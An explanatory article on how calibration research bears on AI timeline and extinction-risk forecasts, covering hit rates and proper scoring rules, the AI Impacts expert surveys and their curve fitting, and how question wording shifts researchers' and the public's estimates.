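# Are AI timeline and risk estimates too confident? What calibration research implies

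## Calibration, date ranges and probabilities

Most forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence are timelines or risk estimates. An AI timeline gives the years in which a forecaster expects some milestone, usually human-level AI, meaning machines that can do almost all the work people do. A risk estimate gives a single probability that AI will cause a stated catastrophe, such as human extinction, by a stated date. Both express confidence as well as a best guess, and the confidence can be wrong even when the guess is reasonable.

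Calibration research compares how sure people say they are with how often they turn out to be right. As early as 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, wanted every weather prediction to carry a single number showing the forecaster's confidence. Psychologists later studied calibration in the laboratory, and by the time *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the field, it had a settled vocabulary and one very persistent result. The vocabulary comes first here because people who argue about AI forecasts often use "overconfident" to mean several different things.

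### Reading a date forecast

A date distribution is the set of probabilities a forecaster assigns to an event happening by each future year. For example, a hypothetical forecaster in 2026 might give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 30% by 2035, 50% by 2040, 70% by 2050, 75% by 2055, 90% by 2070 and 95% by 2080. The remaining 5% covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives.

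Her median is 2040, the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. Her 80% range runs from 2030, by which she gives arrival a 10% chance, to 2070, by which she gives it a 90% chance. The remaining 10% is the chance that it comes after 2070 or never.

The median is ten years above the bottom of the range and thirty years below the top. Date forecasts are often lopsided like this because the event can't happen earlier than now but can be delayed more or less indefinitely. Statisticians call the stretched-out late part a long right tail. The median alone doesn't show how wide or lopsided the range is. Someone whose 80% range was 2038 to 2043 could have the same median but be much more certain about the date.

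### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if, over the long run, her stated confidence matches how often she is right. For example, 80% of her 80% ranges contain the true value. The share of ranges that contain the true value is called the hit rate. Overprecision is giving ranges that are too narrow for the stated confidence, so that the hit rate falls below it.

In *The three faces of overconfidence*, Collins follows the psychologists who separate overprecision from overestimation (thinking you did better than you did) and overplacement (thinking you are better than other people). A forecaster who is sure that human-level AI will arrive in 2028 and one who is sure that it won't arrive this century may both be overprecise. Expecting AI early or late is not in itself a form of overconfidence.

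Calibration alone is fairly easy to achieve, however. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. In each round the computer drew a number to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. One simulated forecaster used the current state. Another ignored it and issued the same distribution every time, like someone who always forecasts tomorrow's temperature from the historical record. Both were calibrated, with 90% ranges that contained the outcome 90.0% and 90.7% of the time. But the ranges were 3.29 units wide for the forecaster who used the current state and 4.65 for the one who ignored it.

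Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is. Gneiting and colleagues say forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Between two calibrated forecasters, the sharper one is preferable because she rules more out. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so anyone can measure it on the day of publication, whereas calibration depends on the forecasts and the outcomes together. Readers can therefore see how wide an AI timeline is today, but it is much harder to find out whether that width is justified.

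### Wrong place, wrong width, wrong shape

You can't tell from a low hit rate alone what went wrong. Suppose that, over many questions like this one, the true dates would follow the distribution of the invented forecaster above. We can compare her with three colleagues who each make a different mistake.

| Forecaster | 10% year | Median | 90% year | True dates before the range | Inside it | After it or never |
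|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | 2030 | 2040 | 2070 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Ten years too late | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Half as wide | 2035 | 2040 | 2055 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Right tail missing | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 10% | 60% | 30% |

The second and third rows have the same hit rate, 45%, for different reasons. The "ten years too late" forecaster's range is wide enough but in the wrong place. Widening it would raise the hit rate, but the proper fix is to shift it earlier. The "half as wide" forecaster has the right median but underestimates how far the true date could be from it, which is overprecision in the strict sense. The forecaster with the missing right tail is accurate up to 2040 but then goes wrong, giving a 10% chance to everything after 2050 when the correct figure is 30%. Widening that range equally on both sides would make the accurate half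 wrong.

With a long run of outcomes it is possible to tell these faults apart. For each outcome, write down the probability that the forecaster had given to values no higher than what actually happened. If she is calibrated, those numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gneiting and colleagues describe the common departures: the numbers pile up at both ends when the ranges are too narrow, bunch in the middle when they are too wide, and slope towards one side when the forecasts are biased. (A missing right tail would show up as a pile at the top end only, with the lower half looking normal.)

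A good overall hit rate can also hide bad forecasts. In the same simulation, one forecaster was too high a third of the time, too low a third and too vague the rest. This forecaster's 90% ranges still contained the outcome 89.5% of the time, because the errors offset one another.

### When the forecast is a single probability

A risk estimate is too confident when it is too close to 0 or 1. Unlike a date range, it has no width, so it can't be too narrow. Someone who puts the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2% also puts the chance of no such extinction at 98%, and that 98% could be overconfident. In the test Lichtenstein and colleagues use, 80% of the statements to which a person gives probability 0.8 should turn out true. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, underconfident. Similarly, if one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gave a 2% chance happened,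 her 2% was too close to zero.

Whether a risk estimate is too confident is a separate question from whether it reflects too much or too little worry. A forecaster becomes less confident if she raises her estimate from 2% to 10% or lowers it from 95% to 85%, but the first change makes her more alarmed and the second makes her less alarmed. Moving closer to 50% does not always improve a forecast. If the events that someone puts at 10% happen 1% of the time, she is underconfident.

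Some people give a range for the probability itself, such as "between 5% and 20%". This can usefully show how much their view might shift, but nobody can compute a hit rate for such ranges, because we only observe whether the event happens. On the subjective view of probability that Lichtenstein and colleagues adopt, there is no correct probability that could fall inside or outside the range.

### Two scores

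Once the outcomes are known, forecasters usually get a score that reflects both calibration and sharpness. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score, averaged over many forecasts, splits into parts, one of which measures calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to ten events and seven happen. Her average score is 0.22. Of that, 0.01 is the penalty for saying 80% when 70% was right. The other 0.21 remains because she gave the same number to the seven events that happened and the three that didn't. Perfect calibration would have improved her score only to 0.21, but knowing more about the events could have improved it much further.

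The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. For the same 80% forecast it is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22, and again lower is better. It also works for date distributions, using the probability density at the true date in place of the single probability.

Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting what she believes rather than shading her estimate to look cautious or bold. But the scores diverge at extreme probabilities, where many risk estimates fall. If a catastrophe happens, the Brier score gives almost the same penalty to a forecaster who had said 1% (0.980) and one who had said 0.1% (0.998). Under the log score they get 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who had said 0% gets an infinite penalty. Which score is appropriate depends on how much it matters to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one.

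### People's ranges are usually too narrow

The stubborn result is that ranges contain the truth much less often than the people who give them expect. In the 1976 review, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2% of them, and they called the bias nearly universal. Three decades later McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put the typical hit rate of 90% ranges at 30% to 60%. Expertise helps less than one would hope. They asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so that each group was expert on half of the questions. Where the answer was a percentage, the experts' 90% ranges hit 44% of the time and the novices' 41%. The experts' ranges sat closer to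 the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled. (Where the answer was a quantity, experts did somewhat better, 43% against 36%.)

Most of these studies ask about facts that are already settled, not future events. But some real forecasts show the same pattern. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study in which 90% ranges for exchange rates a day or a week ahead contained the true value only 40% to 56% of the time, and professionals did no better than novices. The size of the bias also depends on how the question is asked. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, which argues that the case for human overconfidence is overstated, cites an experiment in which people's 80% ranges were right 39% of the time when they gave a range directly and 57% when they judged the low and high ends separately. For chance events with known odds, *Wide of the Mark* found that people's distributions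 were too wide. The laboratory evidence therefore doesn't provide a single correction for all forecasts. It does give reason to presume that date ranges for human-level AI are too narrow, because 80% ranges fell more than twenty points short even with the better method of asking, and the arrival date seems more like an unfamiliar quantity than a roll of dice.

### Why one event can't settle it

It is hard to check AI forecasters' calibration directly because human-level AI will arrive at most once, and even after the fact, a single outcome is weak evidence of calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that if a person gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it turns out to be false, that does not invalidate the assessment, but if only 25 of 10,000 independent statements given that probability were true, that would show something was badly wrong.

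A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time, while an overprecise forecaster's might contain it only 45% of the time. A hit is then only about 1.8 times as likely for the calibrated forecaster as for the overprecise one. A miss is 2.75 times as likely for the overprecise forecaster, but a fair-minded person could still attribute it to bad luck. Over twenty independent questions, the calibrated forecaster would average 16 hits and the overprecise one 9, so the two would be hard to confuse.

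Asking more people does not help either. The large surveys of AI researchers collect thousands of date forecasts, but they all concern the same few events, so their errors will be shared. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about this design, in which many people answer a handful of items, because one deceptive item can make a whole group look badly calibrated. An item that happens to match the group's guesses could also make it look better calibrated than it is.

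There is not yet an outcome to check these forecasts against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, lists the absence of resolved forecasts among the basic obstacles to judging predictions of artificial general intelligence, its term for roughly human-level systems. Extinction forecasts are even harder to judge, because only extinction would count against a low estimate, and nobody would be alive to score it.

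The evidence therefore has to be indirect. Researchers can check how well forecasters did on smaller AI questions that have since resolved, how well experts in other fields did over decades, and whether forecasts contradict each other or change with the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues caution that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a system will reach a given test score by next year but poorly calibrated on when machines will match human abilities in general.

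## How wide AI researchers' date forecasts are

Most of what we know about AI researchers' stated uncertainty comes from one series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Every respondent gave three points on a probability distribution over dates, so the surveys contain thousands of estimates of how far off the best guess might be, though journalists and other researchers usually quote the result as a single year, such as 2047.

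### Who answers, and what they give

The 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) sampled people who had recently published at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The team invited around 20,000 authors and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15% according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. To keep people with strong views about AI risk from dominating the responses, the team described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress and paid participants. Grace and colleagues note that being experts in AI research doesn't make the respondents experts in forecasting.

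The survey uses two descriptions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) means that machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both concern feasibility, not adoption. To keep the survey short, the team assigned people to questions at random. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for FAOL.

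Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL), a format that tends to produce later dates. In the first format, the 10% and 90% answers are the ends of an 80% range, so respondents name each end separately. Naming the ends separately reduced overprecision in the experiment that Mandelkern's essay cites, but did not remove it.

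### From three points to a pooled date

Three points don't make a full distribution, so Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero and has a right tail, to each person's answers. One number sets the curve's shape, and another stretches or squeezes it along the time axis. For each respondent, they chose the two numbers that minimized the sum of the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities.

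For example, the median answers for HLMI in the first format were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape value of 1.5, scaled to reach 50% after 20 years, reaches 10% after 4.9 years and 90% after 52.8. The curve would be a good fit for someone who gave those three answers.

The team then averaged the probabilities from all respondents' curves for each year to get a pooled forecast. The date that people quote is the year in which this mean reaches 50%, though other ways of pooling give different dates. In the 2023 survey, the mean for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. For FAOL, it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, even though the two milestones sound nearly the same.

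AI Impacts published its 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 authors in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50% dates moved earlier again, to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. The answers predate all AI developments in 2025 and 2026. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

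| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Medians alone don't show how wide the forecasts are. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues also give the pooled 10% date in two of the surveys, which was 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. The gap between the 10% and 50% dates therefore shrank from 31 years to 20. Much of this narrowing reflects the whole forecast moving closer rather than growing confidence. The 50% date was a bit over five times as far away as the 10% date in 2022 and six times as far away in 2023, so the lower half of the range had not narrowed relative to the time remaining.

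### How far apart the researchers are

The pooled curve hides how much the people behind it disagree. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the 2023 data and tabulated what respondents had typed before anyone fitted a curve. These are the answers, in years from the survey, of those who said when each probability would be reached:

| Milestone and probability | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
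|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| HLMI, 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| HLMI, 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| FAOL, 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| FAOL, 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| FAOL, 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 |

The median column is the best available guide to the width of a typical researcher's range. For HLMI, the medians run from 5 years at 10% probability to 50 years at 90%, so the 80% range is 45 years wide. For FAOL, they run from 40 to 100 years, so the range is 60 years wide. These widths are only estimates, because the person with the median answer at 10% may not be the person with the median answer at 90%.

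The rows show how much respondents disagreed. At least 15% gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within 15 years, while at least 15% thought it would take 50 years or more to reach a 50% chance. Some answers were so extreme that the mean time to a 90% chance was about 457,000 years for HLMI and about a million years for FAOL. This is a good reason to average probabilities instead of years, because a single enormous answer can push an average of years arbitrarily far into the future, whereas a probability can't be lower than zero.

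Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, on the grounds that they describe more or less the same event, and looked at the probability each expert's fitted curve gave for particular years. The middle half of the probabilities ranged from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103.

Some of that spread comes from mixing two milestones and two answer formats. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might say expert opinion is unstable rather than divided. But the spread remains wide even when everyone answers the same question. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. Forecasts for narrower milestones also vary widely. For the chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the middle half of answers ran from 30%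 to 90%.

Some answers about FAOL were very confident. The median probability of FAOL within ten years was 0%, and at least 15% of respondents also put it at 0% within fifty years. Some people no doubt typed 0 to mean "negligible", but because the survey accepted any number, we can't tell them apart from people who meant exactly 0%.

When Adamczewski reran the original method on the HLMI answers, the pooled forecast reached 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. That 60% range spans 79 years, compared with 45 years between the median researcher's 10% and 90% answers, even though a 60% range should be narrower than an 80% range. Part of the difference comes from the later dates given in the other answer format. The rest arises because averaging forecasts that disagree produces a wider spread than most of the individual forecasts have.

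FAOL is the extreme case. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers whose curves put the probability near zero and another whose curves put it near one. The average for those years falls in between, which makes researchers look unsure when many of them are nearly certain but disagree with each other. A wide pooled forecast is therefore no evidence that individual researchers are giving wide enough ranges.

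### What the fitted curves do to individual ranges

The fitted curves also don't always match what people said, which is a problem for studying individual ranges. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not three. Adamczewski checked how large the misses were. The median fit was acceptable, but in the worst 15% or so, the curve matched two of the respondent's answers well and fit the third badly. The third was always the 10% or the 90% answer, so the error affects the ends of the range, which are what a check for overprecision would examine.

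One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the curve fitted to that person's answers put the chance at 99.98%. The fitting reduced the probability that the milestone would take longer than 150 years or never happen from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

The cause is the rule for choosing the closest curve, which minimizes squared error. Squared error depends only on the size of the gap in percentage points, so moving someone from 90% to 99.98% adds about as much error as moving them from 50% to 40%. But the first change turns "probably" into "practically certain", while the second barely alters what the person believes. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, which works like the log score but compares the curve with the stated probability rather than with an outcome. Log loss penalizes the first change about 26 times as heavily as the second, so the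 fitting would produce a different curve.

Adamczewski also tried curves flexible enough to pass through all three points. This removes the distortion at the points individuals gave, but hardly changes the pooled forecast. Changing the rule for closeness or using other standard families of curve also makes hardly any difference to the pooled forecast. He suggests that this is because most of the original fits were decent, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Averaging partly explains it. If 15% of the curves overstated the probability for some year by ten percentage points each, and the rest were right, the average would be off by only 1.5 points.

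This criticism therefore doesn't affect the published HLMI dates of 2027 and 2047. The FAOL date of 2116 needs more care for a different reason. It is 93 years after the survey, but the half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years gave none for dates more than 50 years away. Beyond that point, their curves, which help produce the 2116 date, are extrapolations, whichever family of curves one uses. The raw answers are also a better source than the curves for judging how wide researchers' own ranges are.

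### What the printed confidence interval measures

The charts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* show a band around the pooled curve labeled "95% confidence interval". The band measures sampling error, meaning how much the average would have moved if AI Impacts had heard from a different set of researchers. A reader could easily mistake it for a range of dates that researchers are 95% sure about.

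The team calculated the band using the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the existing respondents, allowing some people to appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the pooled curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated curves form the band.

The 95% interval for the average answer gets narrower as more people respond, even if the new respondents are just as unsure about the date and disagree just as much. The raw answers for HLMI within 20 years suggest a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of about 35 percentage points. With 1,714 respondents, the interval is 1.96 × 35 ÷ √1,714, or about 1.7 points either way. With four times as many respondents and the same standard deviation, it would be half as wide.

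The confidence band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute in the caption to the larger sample, "not respondents' predictions converging". Adamczewski worries that casual readers will miss this. He calculates that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart, so he replaced the confidence interval with a shaded area showing the middle half of respondents. This is an improvement, but the shaded area shows how much the researchers disagree, not how uncertain any of them is about the date. The uncertainty in the pooled forecast shows in how slowly the curve itself climbs, for instance from 20% in 2031 to 80% in 2110.

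The published interval doesn't capture all the error even in the average, because the bootstrap resamples only people who replied. About 85% of those contacted in 2023 did not. AI Impacts found that researchers whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and that as a group they expected HLMI earlier. A complete set of replies might therefore have produced a somewhat earlier date.

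### Stated width and justified width

In 2023, a typical AI researcher gave an 80% range for HLMI about 45 years wide. Some gave far narrower ranges, and their colleagues often gave very different dates. A survey like this can measure the sharpness of forecasts, meaning how narrow they are, but it can't measure their calibration without outcomes to compare them with. The laboratory results suggest that the 80% ranges are too narrow, but the respondents' answers can't confirm that or rule it out. AI Impacts itself advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

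Changes in width are just as hard to interpret. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reported median answers for FAOL of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 for 50% and 200 for 90%. By 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100. The typical 80% range had narrowed from 150 years to 60, and this time it also narrowed in proportion, with the far end falling from four times the near end to two and a half times. Researchers' answers would look the same whether seven years of rapid progress had taught them a good deal about what remains to be done or had made them more confident without teaching them much about the date.

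## How question wording shifts dates and probabilities

Checking whether forecasters are too confident requires measuring their confidence, and the result depends on how the question is worded. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers different wordings of its survey questions. Apart from chance differences, the groups should hold similar beliefs, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording.

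### Naming a year or naming a probability

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, half of the respondents named years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format) and half gave probabilities for set years (the fixed-years format), with each person using one format throughout. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040 in the fixed-probabilities group and 2057 in the fixed-years group. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the headline date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

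The raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated show the same doubling, so the curve fitting didn't cause it. The median answers for HLMI reached 10% after 5 years and 50% after 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format, compared with 10 and 40 years in the fixed-years format.

For some milestones, a typical answer in one group would have been unusual in the other. The median fixed-years respondent gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will get there, whereas a person asked about a particular year can answer 0%.

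The shift was systematic across milestones, so the two formats can't both produce calibrated forecasts. If the true dates fell evenly across the fixed-probabilities distributions, they would repeatedly fall in the early part of the fixed-years ones. Nobody yet knows which format's ranges are misplaced, so a reader can't tell which way to shift them, and the best she can do is widen them.

### Tasks and occupations

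The wording of the milestone matters even more. In the 2023 survey, the pooled 50% date for FAOL, which is about occupations, was 69 years later than the one for HLMI, which is about tasks. The gap was over sixty years in the two earlier surveys and 56 years in the 2024 one. Yet an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

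Grace and colleagues nevertheless don't call the whole gap a framing effect, meaning a change in answers caused by an unimportant change in wording. They don't know what explains the gap, and they say respondents may see the two milestones as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Before answering about FAOL, people estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

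The assumption about disruption probably can't explain much of the gap. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the pooled chance of FAOL reached only 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI was already above 50%. If these were the same event, the chance of FAOL by 2051 would be at least half the chance that there was no major disruption to science until then. For the chance of FAOL to be only 20%, respondents would have to think a major disruption at least 60% likely by 2051, which seems implausibly pessimistic for the average researcher.

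The sequence of jobs is a more plausible explanation. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. But if question order shifts the date, the forecast depends on what the forecaster was thinking about a minute earlier, which makes it hardly more trustworthy than one that depends on the wording.

Grace and colleagues also asked a third question, about how much of the progress towards human-level performance in respondents' own areas had happened since they started working in them. Extrapolating from that pace of progress gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far below the 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

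Readers mostly see only one of these dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known wording effect on a risk estimate comes from a survey of the public. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) introduced a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the chance of various global disasters. The full study, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

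In a follow-up survey, the team asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance, after showing them ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

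The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so we can't tell which had the effect. Percentages might draw people towards the numbers between 1 and 99 that they see every day. Or the examples might have drawn people towards tiny numbers, since both medians were slightly below the chance of a newborn becoming president. Readers of the announcement proposed separating the two effects by showing rare examples to people who answer in percentages and common examples to people who answer "1 in X".

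The experiment also doesn't show which answer is better. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a later post about the tournament, researchers have long known that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Survey designers can also rule out small answers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* discusses a 2015 survey in which the lowest available answer was 1%, labeled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose a number 10,000 times larger.

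### Why ESPAI's risk answers look steadier

AI researchers' answers about extinction varied much less, but AI Impacts also made smaller changes to the question. In 2023 it gave each respondent one of three versions. The basic version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second named human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause instead, and the third added a 100-year limit to the basic version.

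| Version | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median in the second row is twice as high as the median for extinction from AI in general, even though extinction through loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction and so can't be more likely. The gap is large because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. 47% of respondents said so for extinction in general and 51% for extinction through loss of control, a difference small enough to be chance. The 100-year limit lowered the share, as it should.

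AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher's estimate of at least 5% is robust across question variants. This is fair for the three variants it tried, which changed the catastrophe people had in mind. But all three asked for a probability in the usual way, so they can't rule out an effect of answer format like the one among college graduates.

AI Impacts has other reasons to doubt that "5%" means something far smaller. One is that someone who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to type a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. But the graduates' median was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other, so at least some people apparently do answer 5% when another format would lead them to give a far smaller number. A better argument is that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher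 than those of researchers who had thought less about it. If seeing examples of rare events made people cut their estimates drastically, those who had spent longest on the subject should have given lower numbers.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee guessed that it would be weaker among the tournament's experts, who mostly had existing views, and its superforecasters, who are more fluent with probabilities. That's plausible, but an effect far smaller than 750,000-fold could still matter. If the format lowered researchers' answers by a factor of only 100, a 5% risk would become 0.05%.

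### When a share of votes became a probability

Question wording can also mislead the people who report the answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks more than 300 experts for forecasts about AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. It then asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at that point, as the best match for what had happened.

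The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. In November 2025 a reader objected that the experts had predicted how a vote would divide, not how likely each outcome was. A predicted 55% share of the vote in an election isn't the same as a 55% chance of winning it.

Two experts can report the same expected vote share even if one is sure of what will happen and the other is quite unsure. In an invented example, one expert is certain that progress will be middling and that 30% of the panel will choose "slow". Another thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose "slow" and a 70% chance that nobody will. If both report the average share they expect, both write 30%. (If the second reports the most likely share instead, she writes 0%.) The published 23% and 28% made the experts look very uncertain about the pace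 of progress when read as probabilities, but as vote shares they could also come from experts who are certain about the pace and expect their colleagues to disagree.

A co-author of the report defended the design, arguing that the scenarios have no objective test and that asking people to predict the panel's later judgement lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. The institute nevertheless revised the report by early December to describe 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

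The same reader complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since in it AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The reader also objected that respondents had no option for less progress. The author replied that "best matching" covered slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If so, respondents who ticked the same box may have had quite different futures in mind.

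### Vague beliefs or overconfidence?

A respondent's stated range covers what she thinks could happen, but not how her answer might have changed if the question had been worded differently. For the two date formats, this omission is fairly mild, because the 50% dates, 17 and 34 years away, both fall within the typical 80% range for HLMI of 5 to 50 years.

The effect of wording is severe for questions about tasks and occupations. The typical range for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, was 5 to 50 years, and this excludes the median of 70 years for full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns occupations. The typical FAOL range was 40 to 100 years, which excludes the HLMI median of 20. If a researcher treated the two questions as being about the same event and weighted both sets of answers equally, her 80% range would run from roughly 9 to 95 years. That is about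 86 years wide, compared with 45 for HLMI alone and 60 for FAOL alone. This overstates the correction to the extent that people mean different things by the two milestones.

One could argue that none of this is overconfidence, because most researchers have no settled opinion about the date and make up an answer when surveyed. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* raised a similar suspicion about the public's varying estimates of extinction risk, and so asked people how confident they were in each answer.

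Wording probably has so much influence because people's beliefs are vague. But vagueness alone would only make answers noisier. In survey after survey, people asked about fixed years give later dates, so the format must also bias answers in one direction. People who know their views are vague can give wide ranges, but most of those who answered about FAOL didn't. The far end of their typical range was only two and a half times as distant as the near end, even though changing "occupations" to "tasks" was enough to make the median fifty years earlier.

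It may still be unfair to call these respondents overconfident if they would have agreed that they were guessing. But their ranges are too narrow to use as 80% ranges, because the hit rate depends on how often the true answer falls inside them, not on how strongly the respondents felt.

The reply works better for risk estimates. A graduate who moves from 5% to 1 in 15 million goes from 95% sure that humanity will survive the century to more than 99.9999% sure. Either figure could be overconfident, and the experiment doesn't show which. It does suggest that many members of the public have no stable probability of extinction for a survey to measure. AI researchers may be different, and AI Impacts could find out fairly cheaply by asking a random half of them to answer in the "1 in X" format.

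## Disjoint ranges and large revisions as tests that need no outcome

If one forecaster's 80% range for human-level AI ends in 2035 and another's begins in 2040, we already know that at least one of the ranges will miss. Large revisions can also reveal overconfidence before the outcome is known. Someone who was 95% sure of something last year and is 50% sure now was probably too sure last year.

### Ranges that barely overlap

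The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, asked readers of his website roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Half were yes/no questions. For the rest, readers gave a low and a high number and were meant to be 90% sure that the answer would fall between them. One of these questions was what percentage of the other participants in a well-known programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat. A reader with no idea could have answered "0 to 100" and been certain that the range included the right answer.

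In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found that readers' ranges for an AI system's score overlapped so little that no more than half of them could be right, whatever the score. That is 40 points below the confidence the readers claimed, and fewer will be right if the score falls anywhere other than where the most ranges overlap. He says that readers were overconfident in the same way on all of the questions.

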